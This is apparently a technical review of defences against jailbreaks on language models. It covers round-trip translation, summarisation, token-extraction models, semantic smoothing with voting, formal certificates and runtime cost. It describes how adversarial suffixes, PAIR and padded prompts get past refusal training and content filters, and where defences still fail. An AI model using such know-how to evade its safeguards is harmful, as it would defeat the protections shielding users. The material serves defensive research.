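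For an English prompt, the way to get both the disturbance and the English refusal training is to translate it and then translate it back. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, did this with Google Translate. They passed PAIR prompts through one or more languages in turn, returned them to English, and gave the target model a single copy without a vote. The success rate on Vicuna fell as the chain grew longer:

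| Languages between English and English | Attack success rate on Vicuna |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One, chosen at random | 52% |
| Three, chosen at random | 31% |
| Three from outside the Indo-European family | 26% |

The last version matched a chain of five random languages. Yung and colleagues believe that distant languages push translations towards more general terms. In one of their examples, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", which is blunter and should be easier for a model to recognise. Across PAIR prompts for four models, the returned text was 6% to 7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words.

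Translating a prompt through a chain of three languages affects it differently from summarising it. The text hardly gets shorter, so most of the story must still be there, but euphemisms and careful wording tend to disappear. The chain did 10 to 30 percentage points better than having GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts, replace words with synonyms or turn the sentences into the passive. The researchers had to check GPT-4's rewrites by hand because it sometimes returned the original text. A translation program is unlikely to refuse to translate the prompt or start answering it.

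Each extra translation can introduce another error, and the chain of translations also lowered GPT-4's accuracy somewhat on harmless arithmetic problems. Yung and colleagues tested only prompts originally written in English, so their results do not cover attacks written in other languages.

### Summaries in front of an image filter

Attackers can also use padding against programs that generate pictures from text, by having a language model surround the description of a forbidden image with an innocent narrative so that the content filter lets it through. Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024), in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested whether summarising the prompt first would help the filter.

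Their collection has 940 prompts. They left 450 harmless prompts unchanged and used the attack's method to pad the other 490. The padded prompts included both harmless and inappropriate descriptions, so padding alone did not prove bad intent. A small summarising model wrote one set of summaries. GPT-4o wrote another, given two examples and an instruction to recover the style of the original, unpadded prompt. Two classifiers then sorted the prompts. One was GPT-4o with two examples, and the other was a small model that the researchers had trained for the task.

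The results use three measures. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are inappropriate, and recall is the share of inappropriate prompts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Classifier | Text it received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original prompt | 0.33 | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Summary by the small model | 0.82 | 0.75 | 78% |
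| GPT-4o | Summary by GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.79 | 81% |
| Trained classifier | Original prompt | 0.96 | 0.92 | 94% |
| Trained classifier | Summary by the small model | 0.96 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Trained classifier | Summary by GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.00 | 94% |

GPT-4o's F1 rose from 49% to 81% when it classified its own summaries instead of the original prompts, because it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless prompts. Its recall fell, so the gain isn't evidence that summaries expose hidden content. The published rates fit a test set of 235 prompts, 24 of them inappropriate. On that count, GPT-4o caught 23 of the 24 when it classified the original prompts and wrongly flagged about 47 harmless ones. When it classified the summaries, it caught 19 and wrongly flagged 4.

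The trained classifier's results better support the idea that a summary exposes content, because its recall rose to 1.00 with both kinds of summary. But it had already caught about 22 of the 24 prompts, so the gain was two prompts. The study is useful evidence that summaries can make a filter less suspicious of elaborate but harmless text, though only weak evidence that they help it find what an attacker has hidden.

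*Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) describes a system that first filters prompts with a list of 550 suspicious words, patterns for encoded text, and a classifier. When the filter flags a prompt, the system summarises research papers about attacks on language models and gives the summary to the target model as background. Although the paper's full title includes "summarization", the system leaves the user's prompt unchanged.

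This made little difference for most of the five models tested. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and by one to eight percentage points for the others. A separate score for resistance to jailbreaks rose by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score counts phrases such as "exploit" and "bypass" in the prompt and the answer, so it is a poor measure of whether the answer was harmful.

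### Learning what to keep

A general instruction to summarise doesn't specify what to keep, but training can teach a model to extract the request from the framing around it. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) tested rewriting as a defence against persuasive prompts on GPT-4. A summariser trained on both adversarial and harmless prompts cut the prompts' success rate from 92% to 2%, while an untrained summariser cut it to 46% and paraphrasing cut it to 60%.

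Other systems learn to select words from the prompt instead of writing a new sentence. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide whether to keep each word. The training data were about 221,000 harmful and harmless prompts, paired with short versions that contained only the intention. Words that score above 0.5 form the compressed request. In the paper's example, the fictional setting and the role disappear, leaving one plain request. Because the model can only select words, it cannot invent a request, but it can drop a "not" or a condition.

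While Li and colleagues were building the training data, GPT-4o refused to process almost three quarters of the malicious prompts, so they passed those to models with weaker restrictions. Refusals are a practical problem for any summarising defence, because a rewriter that refuses doesn't produce the plain request that the target model was supposed to see. SecurityLingua gives the target model the compressed request alongside the unchanged prompt. *SAID* (2025) also extracts the prompt's core intentions, but uses them only to test whether the original should be refused.

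IBProtector does replace the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, trained a small language model, the extractor, to give every token a probability of being kept. A full stop takes the place of each token that the extractor drops. The method follows a principle called the information bottleneck, under which the best compressed text minimises this quantity:

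α × I(prompt; compressed text) − I(expected answer; compressed text)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much information one thing gives about another. The compressed text should therefore contain little information about the full prompt but a great deal about the right answer, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. α sets how much weight compression gets.

Mutual information is impractical to calculate for long texts, so Liu and colleagues trained the extractor with a substitute:

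loss = answer loss + α × (compactness loss + λ × continuity loss)

The answer loss is high when the compressed prompt leads the target model to assign a low probability to the expected answer, or to make predictions far from those it makes for the original prompt. The compactness loss pushes each token's probability of being kept towards a fixed value r, which the researchers set to 0.5. The continuity loss, weighted by λ, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring tokens so that the extractor keeps phrases instead of scattered words.

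Liu and colleagues compared IBProtector with their own run of SemanticSmooth. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | SemanticSmooth | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR, transfer | 87.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna | Nonsense suffix, transfer | 82.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Vicuna | Three attacks absent from training | 88.6 | 49.2 | 18.9 |
| Vicuna | PAIR, adaptive | 92.0 | 86.0 | 52.0 |
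| Llama-2 | PAIR, transfer | 67.5 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama-2 | Nonsense suffix, transfer | 27.5 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2 | Three attacks absent from training | 29.0 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR, adaptive | 52.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

IBProtector's extractor was trained on PAIR prompts and nonsense suffixes, which gives it an advantage in the transfer results for those attacks. Attacks absent from its training are a fairer test, and on Vicuna it reduced their success rate to well under half the rate under SemanticSmooth. In the adaptive test, PAIR had up to 20 rounds of revision for each of 50 requests. IBProtector raised the average number of rounds on Vicuna from about 6 to nearly 16, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the requests.

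Training the extractor requires gradients from the target model and a shared tokenizer, which an operator cannot get for a closed model such as GPT-4. Liu and colleagues found that an extractor trained for Vicuna also protected other models, including GPT-4. They warn that text with many full stops differs from anything a target model normally reads. Lowering r made the extractor drop more tokens, which reduced both attack success and the share of harmless questions that the model answered. With too little text left, the target model may reply that the request is unclear.

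## Does a rewrite delete the adversarial text or turn it into a readable instruction?

Rewriting stops most nonsense suffixes. The rewriter may delete the suffix, or it may interpret it as part of the request. Suppose a user copies "Write a four-line poem about autumn" from a web page and accidentally includes the stray words "print share cheerful menu". A rewriter that deletes the stray words returns the original request, while one that interprets them might produce a request for a cheerful four-line poem about autumn, laid out for printing.

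In an appendix to the SemanticSmooth paper, Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna usually interpreted suffixes when it paraphrased them. They also concluded that suffixes work by the same strategies as readable jailbreaks, but their evidence for this is weaker, and later studies of models' internals partly contradict the conclusion.

### What became of 100 suffixes

Ji and colleagues had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 prompts, each made of a harmful request and a suffix. They read the paraphrases and sorted them by what the suffix had become, using as categories five strategies that earlier research had found in readable jailbreaks. The right-hand column below shows each kind of change applied to the harmless autumn request.

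| What the suffix became | Cases | A harmless parallel |
|---|---|---|
| An output format | 25 | a poem in four numbered parts |
| A coding style | 23 | a poem written as comments in a program |
| A tone | 17 | a cheerful poem |
| A role or setting | 10 | a poem for a travel guide |
| A language | 8 | a poem in Swedish |
| Nothing (suffix removed) | 17 | a poem |

The suffix disappeared in only 17 cases and became an instruction in the other 83. Instructions about formats and coding styles were the most common, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the many requests in AdvBench that involve computer code.

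The count of 83 is somewhat generous, because several of the printed rewrites still contain unexplained fragments of the suffix, and one listed as a change of language only asks for English. The researchers sorted the rewrites themselves and report no check by an independent rater.

The wording of the rewriter's instruction probably matters too. Vicuna's instruction was to preserve the intent of the prompt and not omit any sentence, which favours interpreting a suffix over deleting it. GPT-3.5, given the shorter instruction from Jain and colleagues, dropped a suffix that Vicuna had turned into a request for an unconventional format and a humorous tone. The target model refused both versions. How often a rewriter deletes a suffix therefore depends on the rewriter and its instruction, and the 17% figure is for one such pairing.

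### Matching answers to rewritten prompts

If a paraphrase recovers what the suffix meant to the model, it should also fit the model's answer to the original, unreadable prompt. Some printed examples fit closely. One suffix contained fragments of words about mathematics and laughter. Vicuna's answer promised mathematics and humour, and its paraphrase of the prompt asked for both. Another suffix included the word "poem", and the answer turned into verse.

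To test this on more cases, Ji and colleagues recruited evaluators through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each item, Vicuna rewrote two prompts that had both worked on it and that made the same harmful request with different suffixes. The evaluator saw both rewrites and Vicuna's answer to one of the original prompts, then chose the rewrite that seemed to have produced the answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

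Some correct choices must have been lucky guesses. If evaluators guessed whenever they couldn't tell, the share they really recognised is twice the share correct, minus one:

| Rewriting operation | Correct choices | Recognised, after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | 62% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 74% | 48% |
| Summary | 68% | 36% |

Ji and colleagues describe the 74% result for paraphrase as close to the 83% of suffixes that became readable instructions. But the two figures measure different things, and evaluators could connect only about half of the paraphrases with their answers once guessing is accounted for.

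The paper gives neither the number of evaluators nor the number of judgements. The 100 paraphrases that the researchers sorted came from this study, so 100 judgements per operation is a plausible guess. Sampling error would then be about nine points either way, so all three results would be above chance, but the differences between them would be too small to rank the operations. With only 50 judgements per operation, the 62% for spelling correction could be due to chance. It is also unclear how many choices evaluators had, because the description of the study specifies two but the worked examples they were shown have three and four. If the real items had more than two, guessing would have scored below 50%, and the results would be more impressive.

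Those worked examples also taught people to look for shared topics. In one, the right choice is the only rewrite that, like the answer, mentions Christmas. The study therefore measures whether the answer and the rewrite picked up the same content from the suffix, not whether that content made the model comply.

### How readable the rewrites are

Ji and colleagues also measured how far each operation turned the prompts into ordinary text. Their first measure was perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

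perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. For the second measure, GPT-3.5 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Text | Perplexity | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2.95 | 4.4 |
| Request with suffix | 8.29 | 2.1 |
| After spelling correction | 4.85 | 3.3 |
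| After past tense | 4.86 | 3.2 |
| After synonym replacement | 5.21 | 3.4 |
| After translation | 3.89 | 2.9 |
| After markdown formatting | 3.01 | 3.2 |
| After paraphrase | 3.42 | 3.5 |
| After summary | 3.50 | 3.4 |

Every operation made the text more predictable and more coherent. Ji and colleagues report that perplexity fell by at least 41%, but in their own figures it fell by 37% for the synonym operation.

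The perplexity scores come from Vicuna, which also generated the rewrites, and a language model usually assigns low perplexity to its own output. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings are a fairer test. They rise by about one point but stay well below the rating for a plain request. The best operation also depends on the measure. Markdown formatting lowered perplexity almost to the level of a plain request, perhaps because headings such as "Task" are easy to predict, but its coherence rating was among the lowest.

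A perplexity of 8.29 is surprisingly low for prompts of this kind, since in another measurement nearly 90% of suffix attacks were above 1,000. The table may give the logarithm of perplexity, so 8.29 would mean a perplexity of about 4,000. The paper does not specify which it reports, but the operations would rank the same either way.

A rewrite would make a prompt more predictable and more coherent whether it deleted the suffix or turned it into a sentence, so neither measure can distinguish the two. Only the manual sorting provides evidence of which happened.

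### Why the target model then refuses

These results suggest that the target model declines because the rewrite leaves the harmful request in ordinary prose, with at most an added condition about tone or format, and refusal training covers such requests.

Ji and colleagues found support for parts of this account. The rewrites are more readable, people can match them to answers better than chance, and fewer attacks succeed. The claim that the model refuses *because* the prose is ordinary is an inference, since no experiment in the paper varied readability alone.

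Some of their other results suggest that a rewrite can stop an attack without making the prompt readable. SmoothLLM's random character swaps stopped most suffixes while making the prompts harder to read. Synonym replacement left the highest perplexity of the seven operations but stopped more suffixes than spelling correction or paraphrase. In one printed example, spelling correction kept most of the odd string and Vicuna still refused. Changing the string may be enough, although turning it into ordinary prose could still help.

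Vicuna refused most paraphrases that openly asked for humour or a particular format, as the suffixes seemed to. This also counts against the idea that suffixes use the same strategies as readable jailbreaks, because a suffix that worked by making such a request should still work when paraphrased. The readable instruction may therefore describe what the answer looked like without explaining why the model gave it.

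### Could the rewriter have invented the instructions?

A rewriter that must turn a string of fragments into a well-formed request may add a meaning the fragments didn't have. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that machine-optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in training data. A rewriter can easily turn one of these nouns into an instruction, for example by expanding "poem" into "and include a poem".

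Using Vicuna both to paraphrase and to answer makes this harder to rule out. Vicuna may write verse when it answers a prompt containing "poem", and may mention a poem when it paraphrases the same prompt. This agreement shows that Vicuna responds to the noun in both roles. That is reasonable evidence of how Vicuna interprets the string, but it doesn't establish that other models would interpret it the same way. A useful control would have been to give the rewriter random tokens or failed suffixes and count how many it also turned into instructions about tone and format.

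*Talking Nonsense* (2024) comes closest to that control, comparing optimised gibberish with random tokens. Models usually responded to random strings by pointing out that they made no sense, but responded to optimised strings with coherent text chosen in advance. The optimised strings were also more orderly than random ones, though less so than natural language. Some contained recognisable topic words. For example, strings optimised to produce passages from Wikipedia often included pieces of the word "Wikipedia", even though the word never appeared in the passages. Optimisation can evidently leave relevant content in a string. However, these models were answering the strings rather than rewriting them, and a rewriter forbidden to omit anything might still make something out of random tokens.

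Two other studies show that unreadable text can carry meaning for a model. Melamed, McCabe and Wakhare (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible prompts that produce much the same behaviour as given natural ones. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, turned short, harmless passages into strings that look like noise to people, then asked models ordinary questions about them. The passages described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. Five models not used to make the strings reached about 82% of their normal accuracy, and about 62% on simple arithmetic problems converted the same way. Shuffling the words and adding stray symbols gave much worse results, so the strings had preserved more than keywords.

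However, Duan and colleagues selected their strings because models could translate them back. Attackers search instead for a nonsense suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Duan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can understand apparent gibberish, but it doesn't show that a model understands these suffixes the same way.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found in *Unnatural language processing* that machine-made and human prompts activated different units inside the models and produced different patterns of attention, even when the outputs were similar. The researchers suggest that only natural language engages the parts of the network that process language as such. A readable paraphrase and the suffix it replaces may therefore have similar effects on the style of an answer but produce them through different processes inside the model.

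### What suffixes do inside other models

The matching study covers a single model from 2023, and suffixes don't work equally well on all models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same search method ineffective on both models it examined, but other researchers have studied suffixes inside several models where they do work.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) tested one effective adversarial suffix on 128 harmful requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal signal fell to roughly the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix but stayed high with a random suffix, which controlled for the effect of simply adding text. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found across several models that the most successful suffixes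 suppress this signal strongly and the least successful barely do.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to the idea of a hidden instruction. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed, through attention, to the last of the fixed markers that chat software inserts between the user's text and the model's answer. In Gemma 2 2B, optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, which included ordinary formatting directives such as an instruction to answer in capitals. The harmful request contributed very little. A suffix that acted simply as a disguised formatting directive should have contributed about as much as the ordinary ones, but the optimised suffixes contributed more.

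This flow of information is also a cause of the jailbreak. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked it, almost all the successful attacks they had sampled failed. A milder intervention, which weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text, cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models. It lowered scores on tests of ordinary ability by at most about two points.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked for recognisable concepts in models' internal states. They had language models write pairs of stories, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and took the average difference in a model's activity as the direction for that concept. They did this for 1,036 concept pairs. In three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, adversarial suffixes shifted the internal state just before the answer towards concepts such as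 generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which fits the idea that a model may treat the suffix as something to decode.

Pushing Qwen3-8B's internal state against these shifts lowered its average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random pushes of the same size lowered it only to 0.377. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201. The researchers had chosen concepts relevant to AI safety, which made safety-related explanations likely. They also warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one.

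The two sets of evidence are consistent if a suffix has two separable effects. Its recognisable words influence the tone, format or subject of the answer, while its exact token sequence draws the model's attention away from the request and weakens refusal. A paraphrase can preserve the words as a readable instruction but is unlikely to reproduce the sequence. This would explain why people could often match the rewrites to the answers even though the rewrites mostly failed as jailbreaks. A study could test this by measuring the refusal signal before and after rewriting, separately for suffixes that the rewrite deleted and those it turned into instructions. If the explanation is right, the signal should recover in both groups.

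## What does rewriting a prompt several times and taking a vote add?

Whether a single rewrite stops an attack depends partly on luck, because both the rewrite and the target model's answer vary between attempts. Smoothing reduces the effect of this variation by having the target model answer several altered copies of the prompt and following the majority. It helps when the attack fails on most copies, but not when the attack works however the rewriter words the prompt.

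In SemanticSmooth, GPT-3.5 labels each of the ten answers as a refusal or as compliance. The system takes the more common label and returns a random answer with that label. If the target model writes a poem for eight copies of the autumn request and refuses the other two, the user gets one of the eight poems. So the vote also protects ordinary users from an occasional mistaken refusal. But it counts only the labels, so if one copy has lost the instruction to end with "rain", the system is as likely to return the poem written from it as any other.

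### From noisy images to rewritten prompts

Smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of a picture, classified each copy and returned the most common label. The noise was much larger than the attacker's change and masked it. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the technique to prove that small changes could not alter a label. Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible version of that guarantee for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

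A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened, so researchers working on text classifiers hid random words or replaced them with synonyms. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to chat models by changing random characters in copies of the prompt. With two copies and 10% of the characters swapped in each, the success rate of nonsense suffixes fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama-2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models.

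The judge can distort such results. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the target model often replied that the question made no sense. Their judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no typical refusal phrases. In SemanticSmooth, GPT-3.5 both labels the answers for the vote and grades the final answer, so a harmful answer it misses in the vote may also be left out of the attack success rate.

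Random character changes made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing instead. Several of them then worked on SemanticSmooth.

### The arithmetic of ten copies

Suppose an attack succeeds on each copy of a prompt with probability p, independently of the other copies. The probability that it succeeds on at least six of ten is:

P(six or more) = sum over t from 6 to 10 of [C(10, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(10 − t)]

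Here C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten.

| Success on one copy | Success on six or more of ten | Success on exactly five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 63.3% | 20.1% |
| 80% | 96.7% | 2.6% |

Taking a vote makes the most common outcome among the rewritten copies even more likely. An attack that works on 30% of copies rarely succeeds against the vote, while one that works on 60% succeeds slightly more often than it would against a single rewrite.

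With ten copies, the vote can end five to five. SmoothLLM treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if more than half of the copies produce harmful answers, so the harmless answers win a tie. SemanticSmooth takes the most common label and has no stated rule for ties. If an attack succeeds on each copy 30% of the time, it would get through the vote 4.7% of the time if ties counted as refusals and 15.0% if they counted as compliance. With nine copies, ties would be impossible and the attack would get through 9.9% of the time.

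The tie rule matters most when there are few copies. With two copies, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if the attack succeeds on both, which explains part of the large improvement from "one extra query".

### When the same prompts keep succeeding

The calculation applies to one prompt at a time. Separate rewrites of the same prompt may well be independent, but different prompts have different chances of success, so putting the average chance into the formula gives the wrong answer.

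If 30% of jailbreaks succeed on every rewritten copy and the rest succeed on none, a vote over any number of copies lets through 30% of them, the same as a single rewrite. A vote can also let through more than a single rewrite. If half the jailbreaks succeed on 60% of their copies and the other half never succeed, a single rewrite again lets through 30% on average, but a vote over ten copies lets through 31.7%, even with ties counted as refusals.

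Ji and colleagues' results allow a rough test of which case is closer to reality. GPT-3.5 was the target model and also wrote the paraphrases, both for the single-paraphrase defence and for the version with ten copies and a vote. The table gives success rates for transfer attacks in per cent. PromptRS improves a jailbreak by random search, and StrongReject and DAN are collections of hand-written jailbreaks.

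| Attack | No defence | One paraphrase | Ten paraphrases and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 53.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| PromptRS | 85.3 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| StrongReject | 10.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| DAN | 15.3 | 14.7 | 13.3 |

Nine more paraphrases and a vote made almost no difference. If every PromptRS prompt had an independent 24% chance of success on each paraphrased copy, at most 6.7% should have succeeded after the vote, even with every tie counted against the defence. Ji and colleagues measured 25.3%. For suffixes, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%, but the measured rate was 7.7%. Most likely, a minority of prompts succeeded on most of their copies while the rest almost always failed. Pratap and colleagues found similar agreement between copies when they tested reframing attacks on newer models.

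The two defences used different paraphrasing instructions, which may explain some of this. But for this difference alone to explain the suffix result, the instruction used with the vote would have to raise the success rate on each copy from about 7% to between a quarter and a third. The vote helped a little more when attackers could prepare for the defence. PAIR succeeded on 45.3% of requests against one paraphrase and 40.7% against ten.

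Voting helped more when the copies had random character changes, where adding copies cut the success rate of suffix attacks on Vicuna from 13.9% to below 1%. With paraphrases, most of the protection seems to come from the rewriting itself. Reporting how many of the ten copies succeeded for each prompt would show whether it does.

### What a formal guarantee needs

An experiment can show that particular attacks failed. A formal guarantee, or certificate, covers every attack within a stated limit, including ones that nobody has tried. For images, Cohen and colleagues proved that if at least a share p of the noisy copies get a certain label, and p is more than half, then the majority label stays the same for every picture within this distance of the original:

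R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the version for two labels. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, but 0.59 gives only 0.11. A radius of 1 allows one black pixel to turn white or a thousand pixels to change by 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified to that radius on 49% of the pictures.

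The proof needs a lower bound on p, a way to measure the distance between inputs, and a known noise distribution. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian lets us calculate how much the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. Because they overlap, the label of one picture limits which labels nearby pictures can get.

A vote over rewritten prompts can supply the lower bound. Suppose all seven copies of a prompt come out safe. If the true probability of a safe copy were p, seven in a row would happen with probability p⁷. The usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p for which p⁷ = 0.025:

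0.025^(1/7) = 0.59

Since 0.59 is above one half, the safe majority among the seven copies is unlikely to be due to chance. Six unanimous copies would also be enough, at 0.54, but five would give only 0.48. With ten copies, at least nine have to be safe to stay above one half. A six-to-four vote decides what the user receives but is weak evidence about how the next ten copies would turn out.

This bound applies to one prompt. Extending it to other prompts would require an agreed way to measure the distance between a request and the same request retold as a story, and a formula for how the likely paraphrases change when an attacker rewords the prompt. Neither exists. Ji and colleagues claim no guarantee for SemanticSmooth, probably because these gaps made it hard to offer one.

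### Guarantees for characters and tokens

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on the assumption that changing k or more characters of the suffix always makes the attack fail. Robey and colleagues use k and the lengths of the prompt and suffix to calculate how often random changes will change at least k characters of the suffix, then put the result into the formula for the vote.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption that an attack always fails once k characters change rarely holds. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters, and levelled off above zero. They therefore assume only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. In their example of suffix attacks on Llama-2, an operator who accepts ε = 5% needs to change at least six characters in the suffix, and they recommend ten copies to stop 95% of attacks. By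 their formula, ten seems generous. With 24 changes in a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, one copy stops the attack about 93% of the time, and two copies stop it more than 99% of the time because ties count as safe. The threshold k still comes from measurements on known attacks, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack that withstands more changes. They leave meaning-preserving rewrites to future work.

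*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Certified Semantic Smoothing, which hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt rather than rewriting it. The model is first fine-tuned to judge requests from fragments. On Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of suffix-type attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% utility on ordinary prompts. Its certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain number of tokens, but a story written around a request can change almost all of them.

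The condition printed for this certificate also looks too weak. If a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows ten of them, and an attacker changes five, about 42% of copies will show at least one changed token. In the worst case, all of those copies could switch from safe to harmful, so more than 92% of the original prompt's copies would need to be safe to keep a safe majority. Under the printed inequality, 60% would be enough for the certificate, even though the attack could then leave only 18% safe. The claim of a guarantee depends on this inequality, unlike the measured success rates.

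*CluCERT* (2025) comes closer to certifying robustness to changes that keep the meaning. It targets attacks such as synonym replacement and calculates its certified radius on a filtered version of the input. But replacing words with synonyms is a much narrower change than retelling a request. No published guarantee seems to cover free paraphrase, translation or summary.

### The cost of ten copies

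SemanticSmooth needs ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements for every prompt, including harmless ones. Ji and colleagues timed it on 50 suffix attacks against Vicuna. The table gives the average seconds per prompt.

| Defence | One GPU | Four GPUs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3.0 times |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 1.74 | 0.32 | 5.4 times |
| SmoothLLM, random swaps | 7.76 | 0.62 | 12.5 times |
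| SemanticSmooth, summary only | 43.82 | 2.27 | 19.3 times |
| SemanticSmooth, operation chosen by a trained network | 51.38 | 3.41 | 15.1 times |

On one GPU, the full system takes 72 times as long as the undefended model. Most of that time is probably spent rewriting prompts, since SmoothLLM also answers ten copies but takes less than eight seconds. Rewriting is slower because a language model has to generate each new prompt token by token, while SmoothLLM uses a program to swap characters almost instantly.

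Four GPUs made the full system fifteen times faster, although splitting the same work four ways should make it at most four times faster. Ji and colleagues say only that the four GPUs ran the rewrites in parallel. The most likely explanation is batching, in which one GPU processes several texts together. On one GPU, SmoothLLM takes about eleven times as long as the undefended model, as if the copies were processed one at a time. Robey and colleagues, also using one GPU for Vicuna, needed 3.66 seconds for two copies and 4.21 for ten, so extra copies can add very little time. If only the four-GPU run used batching, an operator with a single GPU could get much of the same improvement.

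A user's actual wait may also differ from these figures. The undefended model ran three times faster on four GPUs, even though it has no copies to divide among them. Either the system split the model across the GPUs, or it processed several prompts at once and divided the total time by the number of prompts. In the second case, a user could wait considerably longer than 3.41 seconds.

Another form of smoothing takes less computation and doesn't rewrite the prompt. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), Hase, Rashid and colleagues add random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model and combine the noisy versions as the model chooses each word of its answer. They point out that a separate model for paraphrasing or judging adds computation and may itself need defending. Their method requires access to the target model's internals, which users of a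 closed model don't have.

Robey and colleagues argue that smoothing needs less computation than the attack it defends against, because the standard suffix search makes about 256,000 queries and takes roughly 90 minutes on a fast GPU. That comparison doesn't apply to hand-written jailbreaks, which an attacker can copy from a website for free.

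## Should the operation be fixed, drawn at random or chosen by a trained policy?

A smoothing defence that votes over ten rewritten copies of a prompt needs a rule for choosing the operation that produces each copy. The simplest rule is to use the same operation for every copy of every prompt, as in SemanticSmooth's single-operation tests. Uniform sampling draws an operation separately for each copy, with an equal chance for all seven operations whatever the prompt. Policy sampling also draws separately for each copy, but uses probabilities that a trained network computes from the prompt.

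In SemanticSmooth, policy sampling clearly beat uniform sampling on both safety and utility. It gave roughly the protection of summarising and the utility of spelling correction. Most of this benefit probably comes from the policy distinguishing jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

### How the policy chooses and learns

The policy network starts with a pretrained sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns the prompt into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning. A linear layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to give each operation a score. The standard way to turn scores into probabilities, and presumably the one that Ji and colleagues use, is:

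probability of an operation = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all seven operations

Training looks for weights that maximise a reward with two parts:

reward = average over jailbreaks of (+1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance) + average over harmless prompts of (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one)

Ordinary gradient methods cannot maximise this directly, because two language models generate text between the network's choice and the reward. A policy-gradient method learns by trial and error instead. The network draws an operation for a training prompt, the rewriter applies it, the target model answers, and the system scores the answer. The weights then change as follows:

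change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the drawn operation)

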